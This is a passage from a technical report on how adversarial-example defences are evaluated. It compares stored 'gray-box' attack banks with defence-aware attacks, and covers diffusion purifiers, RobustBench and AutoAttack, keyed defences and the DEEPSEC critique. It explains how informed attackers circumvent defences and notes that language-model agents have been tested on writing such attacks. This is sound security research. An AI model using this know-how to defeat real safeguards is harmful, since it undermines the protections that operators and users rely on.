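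PurSAMERE suggests one reason the rankings are wrong. The purifier neutralised nearly every stored attack at all three settings, so the gray-box scores mostly reflect clean accuracy. A small radius scores highest because it does little damage to clean images. The settings lose 3.3, 1.7 and 1.5 points between clean and attacked images, and ranking them by this loss puts them in the right order.

The same adjustment helps with the seven purifiers, leaving only 2 of 21 pairs out of order on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. It works less well for the compression models, where 10 of 28 pairs remain out of order. It also doesn't indicate the level of robustness against an informed attack. DiffPure loses less than one point to the stored attacks and 49 points to the informed one.

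### The defence-aware score is an upper bound too

The measured loss of robustness depends on how well the defence-aware attack is designed. Collaert and colleagues also ran BPDA on their purifiers, and it left DiffPure with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 40.6% under DiffHammer. The attacker's knowledge therefore lowered measured accuracy by 17 points with BPDA and 48 with DiffHammer.

Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack partly because exact gradients need so much memory. A purifier passes the image through a long chain of denoising steps, and computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step. For DiffPure, Nie and colleagues used an approximation that needs less memory and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store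 only the intermediate images and recompute each step when they need it, which takes longer but gives exact gradients. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.69% under the same nominal budget of 8/255, so about 25 points of the original figure were due to the weaker attack.

The best scores in the table may also be too high. In a separate run on 5,000 images, the high-realism version of CRDR scored 24% against a 10-step PGD attack but only 6% against a 400-step one. The low-realism version fell from 9% to 2%, so realism still helped, but robustness was much lower than the main results suggest.

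PurSAMERE held up better when Hoang and colleagues increased the attack from 20 steps to 200 at the largest radius. Its accuracy was 67.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. However, both runs used BPDA, which greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness. An attack with exact gradients might reduce PurSAMERE's accuracy to well below 68%, and might change the order of its three settings again.

### Text and graphs

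Attacks on text classifiers usually replace words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, distinguish two ways of testing a defence against them. In a static attack evaluation, the tester generates the altered sentences once, on the original model, and shows them to every defended model. In a targeted attack evaluation, the tester reruns the attack on each defended model. ("Targeted" here means aimed at a particular model, not at a particular wrong label.)

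The targeted version of the test is harder to pass because the attack can search for words to which this particular model is sensitive. It still isn't the strongest possible test, because the attack uses the defended model's responses but nobody has redesigned it around the defence. For instance, if a defence corrects unusual spellings, rerunning a standard attack may never exploit a gap in the defence's dictionary that a person would spot at once.

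Graph neural networks classify items partly by the links between them, such as citations between scientific papers, and an attacker can add or remove links. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that researchers had tested almost all defences for these networks only on attacks that ignored the defence. They designed new attacks against seven popular defences, and most were no better than an undefended network, or only marginally better.

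One of the defences deletes links between items that have little in common, because standard attacks tend to add such links. An attacker who knows this can add links between similar items instead. Mujkanovic and colleagues also released their altered graphs as a quick check for new defences. Failing on those graphs shows that a defence is weak, but because any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, a defence that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

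Defences for language models show the same pattern. In 2025, researchers found that defences that had done well against fixed attack strings did much worse against attackers who adapted.

### Why some defences lose more than others

A made-up classifier for two-pixel images shows how two defences can score the same on the bank but differently against an informed attacker. It computes 3a − b − 190 from pixel values a and b, and answers "cat" if the result is positive. A picture of a cat has a = b = 100, so its score is 10. The attacker's budget is 8.

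The attacker lowers a, which has a positive weight, and raises b, which has a negative one. The altered picture is (92, 108), its score is −22 and the classifier gets it wrong. This picture goes into the bank. Now consider two defences:

- **Averaging.** The defence replaces both pixels with their average and leaves the classifier alone.
- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new classifier, which computes 0.5a + 0.5b − 90.

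| Picture | No defence | Averaging | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (100, 100) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| From the bank (92, 108) | −22 | 10 | 10 |
| Both pixels lowered (92, 92) | −6 | −6 | 2 |

Both defences look perfect on the bank, because raising one pixel and lowering the other cancels out. An attacker who knows about the averaging lowers both pixels and causes a misclassification. The retrained classifier still outputs "cat" for (92, 92), the worst picture that the budget allows. Retraining moved the decision boundary beyond the attacker's budget, while averaging did not move it far enough. Most of the apparent success of averaging came from the stored perturbation pointing in the wrong direction.

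One of the ten detectors looked for unusual statistical patterns in the digit images and caught attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner traced the patterns to an even more accidental feature, the border of each image, which is almost always pure black in MNIST but slightly brighter after a standard attack. An attacker can evade the detector just by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the detector found no difference between clean and attacked images.

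The PGD-trained FlowPure probably fails for a similar reason. It learned to reverse the perturbations that PGD produces on an undefended classifier, and the bank contains those perturbations. Such learning can be specific to the attack used in training. On CIFAR-100, the FlowPure trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack kept 75.5% accuracy against that attack but 28.7% against PGD, with the attacker unaware of the purifier in both cases.

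Randomness makes the informed attacker's task harder, since one perturbation has to work for most of the random draws. That may be why the noisy purifiers kept 30–40% while the two deterministic versions of FlowPure kept 1%. But randomness also means that the system can classify the same image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Collaert and colleagues submitted each image ten times and also reported a stricter score, which counted an image as correct only if the system got it right every time. On that score, DiffPure reached only 73.7% on clean images and 17.7% against the informed attacker.

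Other defences do worse on the bank than against a direct attack. Kurakin and colleagues describe gradient masking as breaking the attacker's optimiser while barely moving the decision boundaries. PGD then fails on the defended model, but attacks from an undefended model still work because the boundaries are nearly the same. Hyperprior fits this description, scoring 78.7% under direct attack and 27.2% on the bank. A gray-box test is good at exposing this fault but poor at exposing weaknesses in defences like the averaging one, which make the stored perturbations ineffective.

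Adversarial training is the main example of a defence that can move the boundary. The networks of Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked images correctly when the attacker had full access. But Kurakin and colleagues warn that adversarial training often teaches a network to mask its gradients instead, and the network that scored 1.8% against DeepFool had also been adversarially trained.

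A purifier that offers protection of its own should make a robust classifier more robust when placed in front of it. Athalye and colleagues tested this with PixelDefend, which was claimed to give 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier. An informed attack cut that to 9%, and PixelDefend added no robustness when placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Räber and colleagues placed the high-realism CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard, and accuracy fell for all eleven.

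## Why use a gray-box test when stronger tests exist?

A defence-aware attack often lowers a defence's score by tens of points compared with a bank of stored attacks, and it can reverse the ranking of defences. There are still good reasons to run a gray-box test, but each supports a narrower claim than "this defence is robust".

### The objection from cryptography

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, applies this principle to machine learning: a system should be secure even against attackers who know everything about it except the value of a key. Designs leak when engineers change jobs or customers take products apart, and replacing a design takes far longer than replacing a key. Defences against adversarial examples are especially hard to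 hide because their inventors usually publish them, so an attacker who suspects that a shop uses a purifier has only a fairly short list of purifiers to try.

Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker can't see inside the model. They see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some failed even this easy test. By 2019 they regretted not making that clear, and they asked other researchers not to cite their work to justify such tests.

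Carlini and colleagues conclude that even researchers who have no real attacker in mind and only want to measure scientific progress need to estimate the model's greatest vulnerability. A gray-box score gives only a lower bound on that vulnerability.

The same guidelines still recommend a version of the test. To catch gradient masking, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to also build attacks on the undefended baseline and check whether they transfer to the defended model. They treat successful transfer as strong evidence against the defence but give failed transfer very little weight.

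### Attackers who have only public models

Some attackers know little about the model they target. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who downloads public models for the same task, runs known attacks on them and hopes that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target. They expect this to become the most common threat to security-sensitive systems, because it needs few resources and because defenders can make other attacks harder by hiding the weights and limiting queries.

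PubDef trains a classifier on attacks from a few public models. The evaluation used 264 transfer attacks, made by applying 11 methods to each of 24 public models. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 88.6% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, about 20 points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design. PubDef's clean accuracy was 96.1%, almost equal to an undefended model's. Its accuracy under white-box PGD was 0%.

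An operator can use both results, expecting about 88.6% accuracy against attackers who behave like the tested ones and 0% if the weights leak. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private source model and might get past the defence. Attackers can also query the defended model. The Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores, cut accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise, an existing defence against query attacks, raised this to 79.8% but lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points.

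PubDef's attacker knows more than the one in the basic gray-box protocol. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defender's strategy and picks the most damaging combination of source model and attack method, but lacks the weights, which therefore work somewhat like a secret key. In the basic protocol, the attacker may not even know that a purifier exists. To call that attacker realistic, a tester needs evidence that real attackers won't find out about the purifier or won't bother to adapt to it. This may be true of a seller who doctors one product photo to fool a shopping agent, at least until the purifier becomes well known.

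### Skill and standardisation

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included a defence-aware attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. Their designers had claimed white-box robustness for all thirteen, and almost all had tried defence-aware attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to about that of an undefended model under attack.

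They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Some designers had taken an attack that broke an older defence and reused it without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that was poorly matched to misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could have left the image correctly classified.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient doesn't give the attacker a useful direction. PGD can fail on such a network even when many harmful perturbations exist.

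A white-box test is therefore not necessarily strong. If defence X scores 60% in its designers' white-box test and defence Y scores 40% in its own designers' test, Y may be weaker, or its designers may have attacked it harder.

An attack bank removes this uncertainty, because every defence is tested on the same images and no one can choose weaker attacks for their own. This is probably the best argument for gray-box benchmarks. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame reliance on obscurity for many failed defences, but they also call for standardised benchmarks because differences in settings and implementation make results hard to compare.

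However, the same images can be a harder test for one defence than for another, as the purifier that fell from 92% to 1% showed. A bank of stored images can show that X classified more of them correctly than Y, but not that X is more robust.

Gray-box testing may also save less labour than it seems to. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's team spent five times as long re-implementing the defences they studied as evaluating their security. A gray-box tester also has to get every defence running, so the bank saves only the work of designing attacks, which may be the smaller part for experts.

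Tramèr and colleagues insist that defence-aware attacks "cannot be automated", but this may not stay true. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code for each defence and asked for adversarial examples that beat it. One agent beat 75% of 24 simplified implementations from a Google self-study course, but only 13% of 51 real ones. The best agent on the real implementations beat 21% of them.

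Those agents used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models are much better at long programming tasks, so the figures are probably out of date. If agents become reliable at writing attacks, a benchmark could include a new one for every defence. The attacks would still vary in strength, but the argument that they take too much skill to write would be much weaker.

### RobustBench, the main alternative

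RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, standardises the attack procedure instead of the attacked images. Its standard procedure, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each defended model in sequence:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual classification loss.
2. The same method with a loss based on the gap between the correct label's score and its rivals'. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so a network can't weaken the attack just by producing larger scores.
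3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. The Square Attack, which uses queries instead of gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and nobody has to tune any settings. Because AutoAttack works on the defended model itself, it is a much stronger test than an attack bank. But nobody redesigns it for each defence, and it doesn't work equally well on all of them. *RobustBench* therefore admits only classifiers that meet three conditions:

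- **Their gradients are generally not zero.** Rounding pixel values to a few levels, for example, gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction to follow.
- **They are deterministic.** Randomness makes gradients noisy, and the same image may get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **They don't run an optimisation loop on each input.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

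The organisers argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They preferred a reliable leaderboard to one that accepted every defence.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for defences that meet the conditions. k-Winners-Take-All had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack found 18.5%. The Square Attack caused much of that drop, a sign that the gradient attacks were not working properly. When the organisers ran the Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now displays a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard accepts results from outsiders' defence-aware attacks.

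*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, even simple detectors flag nearly all of its images, and the paper concludes that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, so this is itself a gray-box result. Several detectors with similarly good results failed once Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade them.

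The organisers promised to lift their restrictions if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. In May 2026, the *RobustBench* software page still listed all three restrictions. The best CIFAR-10 model had 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and the best ImageNet model had 59.68% at 4/255. The newest entries on the page dated from 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed the latest code change as 31 March 2025.

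### What could a gray-box benchmark add?

An attack bank works on any system that takes an image and returns a label, so a gray-box benchmark could include many defences that RobustBench excludes.

| Defence | Obstacle for RobustBench | What a gray-box tester has to do |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, reduced brightness levels | No usable gradient | Run each stored image once |
| DiffPure, random crops, added noise | Randomness | Run each stored image several times |
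| Purifiers that search for a cleaner version of each image | Optimisation loop | Run the search once per image |
| Commercial systems with secret weights | Organisers need the model file | Send the stored images to the system |

Gray-box scores are often most misleading for the defences that RobustBench excludes, so the reason for excluding a defence is also a reason to distrust its score on a bank. JPEG compression, for example, had the highest gray-box score of eight compression methods but almost no robustness against an informed attacker.

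A missing gradient is a weak reason to run only the gray-box test, since BPDA gets around many such obstacles. Computing time is a better reason, because a tester may have thousands of images and dozens of defences to evaluate. But a real attacker may need only one image to fool the system and can spend much longer on it. A tester with limited computing time could run the bank on everything and use defence-aware attacks on a smaller sample of images.

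### Secret keys and secret methods

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a key secret. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for such a secret. The defender must be able to replace it efficiently after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for every input can qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed secret vector added to the model's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A secret purification method fails the first, because the defender would have to invent a new method after a leak.

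In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran and colleagues (2018) proposed a defence that uses a secret key to shuffle an image's pixels before classification. Their attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data and can see the classifier's output for any input, but lacks the key. According to *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), this worked on small pictures of digits and clothes but greatly reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because shuffling the whole picture destroys its spatial structure.

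AprilPyone and Kiya instead divide the image into small blocks and use a key to scramble the values within each block, leaving the blocks in place. They train the classifier on images scrambled with the same key. Their attacker has the weights and the algorithm and runs PGD through the scrambling with a guessed key. On CIFAR-10, their best version scored 92.30% on clean images and 91.48% under this attack at a budget of 8/255. They call the test white-box because they don't count the key as part of the model, but it is gray-box in this report's terms.

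A shuffling key could arrange the 48 values in a 4 by 4 pixel colour block in about 10⁶¹ ways. An attacker could not try them all, but may not need the right one. Carlini and colleagues warn that a perturbation that works for a moderate number of random choices often works for the others too. In defective networks, for example, keeping the dead neurons secret made almost no difference when the weights were already secret.

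The scrambling key also fits the two conditions imperfectly. Replacing it means retraining the classifier, which is slow for a large model. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees outputs produced with the correct key, but anyone who can submit pictures to the deployed classifier and read its answers would see them. Taran and colleagues more safely assumed that their attacker could see these outputs.

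Comparisons between keyed defences and defences without a key also need care. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) reports that a keyed defence beat adversarial training in nearly every test, even when the weights of its classifier and denoiser were public. The attacker had the full gradient of the adversarially trained network but lacked the keyed defence's key, so part of the advantage came simply from having a secret.

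A bank of adversarial examples built on an ordinary base model is too weak a test for a keyed defence, because the attacker uses neither the published method nor the secret key. A better test would generate attacks through the published method with many randomly chosen keys, then run them on the system with the real key.

### Which claims can a gray-box result justify?

Suppose a defended model classifies 70 of 100 stored adversarial images correctly, as in the invented example at the start of this report, and the tester hasn't run a defence-aware attack.

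| Claim | Does the gray-box result justify it? |
|---|---|
| "The defended model classified 70% of the stored images correctly." | Yes |
| "An attacker who knows the defence can reduce accuracy on these images to 70% or less." | Yes, with the same budget, because that attacker can use the stored images |
| "Defence X did better than defence Y on this bank." | Yes, if the difference is larger than chance would explain |
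| "The defence will stop most attacks by dishonest sellers." | Only with evidence that sellers use similar attacks and don't adapt |
| "Defence X is more robust than defence Y." | No |
| "The defence is robust to changes of up to 8/255." | No |
| "The defence is secure because attackers don't know about it." | No |

A score of 8% would justify a stronger conclusion, that the defence fails on this test set even against an attacker who ignores it.

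What the attacker knows belongs in the same sentence as the score, rather than in a footnote, where the designers of the winning 2017 denoiser put it. An accurate claim would be: "The defended model classified 70% of the images correctly under PGD attacks built on the undefended model, and we did not test an attacker who knows the defence."

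## When is a shared set of attacks unfair?

If every defence faces the same altered images, the comparison seems fair, since no defence gets easier pictures than its rivals.

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build *DEEPSEC*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences under uniform conditions. Nicholas Carlini's reply, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019), calls the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". Some of the faults were ordinary mistakes, but others can affect any benchmark that uses an attack bank.

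### How DEEPSEC worked

DEEPSEC contained 16 attacks and 13 defences, three of which were detectors. It used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Ling and colleagues followed the same steps for each:

1. They trained an undefended classifier and randomly chose 1,000 images that it classified correctly.
2. They ran the attacks on this classifier and stored the altered images.
3. They built the defended models.
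4. They ran the stored images through each defended model.

Ling and colleagues used the basic gray-box protocol with an unusually varied set of attacks. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective, and that those that retrain the model usually did better than the others.

### What Carlini objected to

The DEEPSEC paper described its setting as "non-adaptive and white-box", where the attacker fully knows the target model but is unaware of any defence. Carlini argues that a white-box test has to run the attacks on the defended model itself, even if the attacks aren't adapted to the defence. By that standard, DEEPSEC tested only whether attacks transfer to the defended model. In a GitHub discussion, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the developers replied that their paper stated this assumption about the attacker early on. Carlini wanted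 it in the abstract and conclusions too, because a conference speaker had already cited the paper as evidence that defences work in the white-box setting.

**Averages over different kinds of attack.** DEEPSEC averaged each defence's accuracy over all the attacks. Some of them limit the largest change to any value (ℓ∞), some the Euclidean length of the perturbation (ℓ2), and one the number of values changed (ℓ0). Carlini works out that an average of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 5% of the time, and then pick a random attack of that kind, which no real attacker would do.

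A defence's average score weights each kind of attack by how many the platform included, and these weights can decide the ranking. Suppose defence X scores 80% against ℓ∞ attacks and 40% against ℓ2 attacks, while defence Y scores 50% and 65%. With equal weights, X leads by 60% to 57.5%. If the organisers add more ℓ2 attacks until they make up 70% of the bank, Y leads by 60.5% to 52%.

In another GitHub thread, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), the developers defended averages as a measure of "statistical" security. They pointed out that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither is perfectly secure. But a statistical comparison needs data on the attacks users actually face, which DEEPSEC didn't have. Carlini replied that worst-case accuracy can also rank imperfect defences: the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues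 kept roughly 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PixelDefend kept 9%.

A shared set of attacks can be unfair when it tests a defence outside its stated scope. Mądry and colleagues designed their CIFAR-10 defence for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, or 8/255. DEEPSEC also tested it with other kinds of perturbation and with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times as large. Some of its other tests allowed 0.5 or more. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier could be expected to recover the label.

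The developers replied that a powerful attacker can exceed the budget. That is a good reason to test larger perturbations, as long as the correct label is still recognisable. But a low score on such a test only shows that the defence doesn't work beyond its stated scope. Carlini asks researchers to say so when they test a defence under a different threat model.

Faulty code can make a shared set of attacks unfair. DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method fooled its MNIST classifier 30.4% of the time at a budget of 0.3. Carlini's version of the attack fooled the same classifier 66% of the time. PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time in DEEPSEC, compared with 100% in earlier work. These errors made the attacks too easy for every defence to resist. An error in one defence's code is worse for a ranking, because it affects only that defence. Carlini found three problems with DEEPSEC's version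 of PGD adversarial training, which ranked below a simpler form of adversarial training.

A shared set of attacks can be unfair when results are reported without error bars. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's fast-gradient attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If another attack varied as much, two single-run results would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Storing the images means every defence is tested on the same random draw, but a different draw might still reverse the order of two defences with similar results.

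In an early draft of the critique, Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC adjusted the detectors' thresholds separately for each attack. In practice, a detector's operator can't do this because they don't know which attack is coming. The adjustments were meant to equalise the false alarm rates, but these still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. A detector that flags more harmless images usually catches more attacks too, so the detection rates weren't comparable.

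### The 866 missing images

DEEPSEC scored defended models only on the altered images that had fooled the base model, which makes it hard to compare two of its attacks, LLC and ILLC. LLC takes a single step towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many smaller steps. ILLC is much stronger on undefended models, but LLC seems to do more damage in DEEPSEC's results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

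| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images that fooled the base model, out of 1,000 | 134 | 1,000 |
| Defended model's accuracy on those images | 61.2% | 83.7% |
| Share of those images that fooled the defended model | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| Number of those images that fooled the defended model | 52 | 163 |

Neither the percentages nor the counts of recorded successes give a sound comparison of LLC and ILLC, because DEEPSEC didn't report how the defended model did on the other 866 LLC images. LLC looks more than twice as effective by percentage, but ILLC has about three times as many recorded successes.

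If none of those 866 images fooled the defended model, LLC's success rate would be 52 out of 1,000, or 5.2%. If all of them did, it would be 91.8%. The two attacks would tie if 111 of them (12.8%) fooled the defended model. We can conclude that ILLC is stronger on this network only if we assume that the true share is below 12.8%.

Although these images failed to fool the model that LLC attacked, the defended model could misclassify some of them even without the attack. Ling and colleagues chose images that the *base model* classified correctly, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey misclassified 12.9% of clean images, almost exactly the share needed for a tie.

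The share is probably lower here, because the base model classified all 866 pictures correctly before and after the attack, which suggests they are relatively easy. ILLC is therefore probably the stronger attack on this network too. Ling and colleagues could have found out by running the missing images through the defended model.

In *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (2019), the developers replied that the table measured defences against successful adversarial examples, and that readers shouldn't treat its figures as attack success rates. Carlini agreed but expected people to cite the table as evidence that LLC was stronger.

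DEEPSEC tested all the retrained and transformed models on the same 134 LLC images, so the missing images are less of a problem when comparing those defences under LLC alone. The missing images matter more in an average over attacks, where the 134 LLC images have the same total weight as the 1,000 ILLC images. The selection also fixes the base model's score at 0%. A second undefended network would probably score above 0%, because attacks rarely transfer completely, so a positive score on these images doesn't show that a defence works.

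### "None of us can guarantee" the best attack

The developers justified the design mainly by arguing that a defence-aware attack depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge and skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best one.

Tramèr and colleagues showed this by breaking thirteen defences, and it is a reasonable argument for including a fixed set of attacks in a comparison.

An attack can be informative without being the best one. If it reduces a defence's accuracy to 0%, a better attack can't change the conclusion. If accuracy stays above 0%, the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, usually a tighter one than stored attacks give. Uncertainty about the best attack is therefore an even greater problem for DEEPSEC's own results.

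The reply also omits an intermediate option. Ling and colleagues could have run their 16 attacks, unmodified, directly on each defended model that allowed it, without inventing a new attack for each defence. In the same discussion, the developers said that their code could do this for most of the defended models if the user swapped in a different model file. Carlini had doubted that the code supported it, and noted that many of the defences have no usable gradient or mask it. Against those defences, unmodified attacks might have failed because of the gradient problem rather than because the defence was robust, but the results for the others would have been closer to the white-box test that the paper described.

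### Should every defence use the same network?

The developers' wish for equal conditions also affected how they built the defences. Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training, and they trained their MNIST model for 83 passes through the data. DEEPSEC used a smaller network and 20 passes. It also trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, whereas the original method used only attacked ones.

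In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), the developers admitted that the mixture was a mistake but thought it was harmless. They stood by the other two choices. Every defence had the same architecture and training settings as the base model, and they thought that tuning each defence for its best performance "could be unfair".

Aleksander Mądry largely agreed with Carlini. Mądry's group had found that mixing in clean images made models less robust. Mądry wrote that comparing defences with a fixed architecture and training time could be valid, but that the other settings would then need retuning, because values chosen for a large network and long training may work badly for a small network. Mądry warned against drawing broad conclusions from a setting that could "cripple" one of the defences.

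The two sides were partly answering different questions. A company that can only run a small network needs to know which defence works best at that size, and DEEPSEC's approach could have shown this if each defence had been properly tuned. A researcher who wants to know how much protection adversarial training can offer has to use the network the method requires.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) made the opposite choice in a later benchmark, using the original code and trained models from each defence's designers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* lists several of DEEPSEC's flaws and describes how they tried to avoid them. They also ran attacks under several threat models and plotted accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets. Using the original code and models prevents re-implementation errors, but it meant the CIFAR-10 defences ran on very different networks.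 One used a simple five-layer network, another a large Wide ResNet, and a third a combination of three 110-layer networks. A difference in scores might come from the network as much as from the defence.

The designers' own code can also be wrong. In *Yet another broken defense*, Carlini describes a paper that a top conference had accepted despite a bug. The researchers changed the defence after Carlini told them about the bug, but the new version had one too.

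### Equal inputs and equally hard tests

Even with correct code and careful scoring, the same images can be a harder test for one defence than for another. Let $R^*(D)$ be the accuracy that defended model $D$ would keep on the test images under the strongest possible attack within the budget, and let $s(D)$ be the amount by which the bank overestimates it:

$$s(D) = \mathrm{RA}_{\text{bank}}(D) - R^*(D)$$

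The difference between two defences on the bank is then

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{bank}}(X) - \mathrm{RA}_{\text{bank}}(Y) = \big[R^*(X) - R^*(Y)\big] + \big[s(X) - s(Y)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in robustness, which is usually what readers want to know. The second is zero only if the bank overestimates both defences' robustness by the same amount, that is, if the test is equally hard for both. Using the same images for both defences doesn't guarantee this.

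Two of the purifiers that Collaert and colleagues tested show how large the second bracket can be. On the stored attacks, the version of FlowPure trained on PGD attacks scored 92.2% and the version that uses random noise scored 88.8%, a lead of 3.4 points for the first. Against the informed attacker, they scored 1.2% and 43.1%. If we take those last two figures as estimates of $R^*$, the first version was 41.9 points less robust than the second, but the stored attacks overestimated its robustness by 45.3 points more than they did the second's.

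### Why a bank favours some defences

One reason a shared set of attacks can be unfair is that a defended model can do well just by being different from the source model. Carlini compares this to building a "middle-endian" computer. Computers normally store a large number as a series of bytes, starting from either the largest part or the smallest, but this one would store the smallest part in the middle. Existing malware would stop working on it, but only because nobody had written any for it yet.

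Differences in transfer are large and consistent enough that Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use them to measure how similar two models are. Their score is based on the average

$$T(A,B) = \frac{1}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \Big(\mathbf{1}\big[A(x_B) \neq y\big] + \mathbf{1}\big[B(x_A) \neq y\big]\Big)$$

Here $X_{AB}$ is the set of images that both models classify correctly, $y$ is the correct label, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are versions of image $x$ attacked on model A and model B. If 20% of the attacks built on A fool B and 40% of those built on B fool A, then $T$ is 30%. (The published score is the logarithm of this percentage.)

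Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet classifiers in this way, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 images. The classifiers had similar accuracy on clean images, between 79% and 83%, but they fell into groups that largely followed their designs, and the basic type of network mattered most. ResNet-50 was grouped with other convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image, while several vision transformers, which compare distant parts of the image, formed another group. A transformer would therefore tend to score higher than another ResNet against a bank built on ResNet-50, even if neither had a defence.

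Hwang and colleagues define similarity by transfer, so their result doesn't explain why attacks fail to transfer. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) measured similarity separately, by comparing how networks respond internally to the same images, and found a much less clear link between similarity and transfer. A model based on this measure predicted transfer success with over 90% accuracy for black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, but the results varied between subsets of the data. DenseNets had unusually low similarity to the other networks, yet complex networks, which Klause and Bunzel say include DenseNets, were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks.

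A benchmark therefore can't correct for the advantage just by measuring how different each defended model is and deducting points. It is better to reduce the advantage by building the bank of attacks on several source models.

A defence also has an advantage if it was trained on attacks like those in the bank. The simpler adversarial training that had the best average in DEEPSEC on CIFAR-10 may have benefited in this way, since it learns from quick attacks of a kind the bank also contained. A defence can learn the patterns an attack tends to leave without seeing the exact images in the bank. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini estimates that well over half of more than 200 defence papers had already introduced defences that work if the attacker is limited to existing attacks. Hiding the final attacks from the designers helps, but a new set of PGD images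 will still favour a defence trained on PGD.

A defence may gain accuracy on the shared attacks by losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Heavy blurring, for example, can erase a perturbation along with details that the classifier needs. Suppose defence X scores 96% on ordinary images and 70% on the shared attacks, while defence Y scores 84% and 74%. If one image in a hundred is attacked, X classifies 95.7% of all images correctly and Y only 83.9%. Y is more accurate overall only if attackers have altered more than three-quarters of the images. DEEPSEC evaluated performance on ordinary inputs separately, and a benchmark should report it next to the score on the shared attacks.

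## On which models should the attacks be generated?

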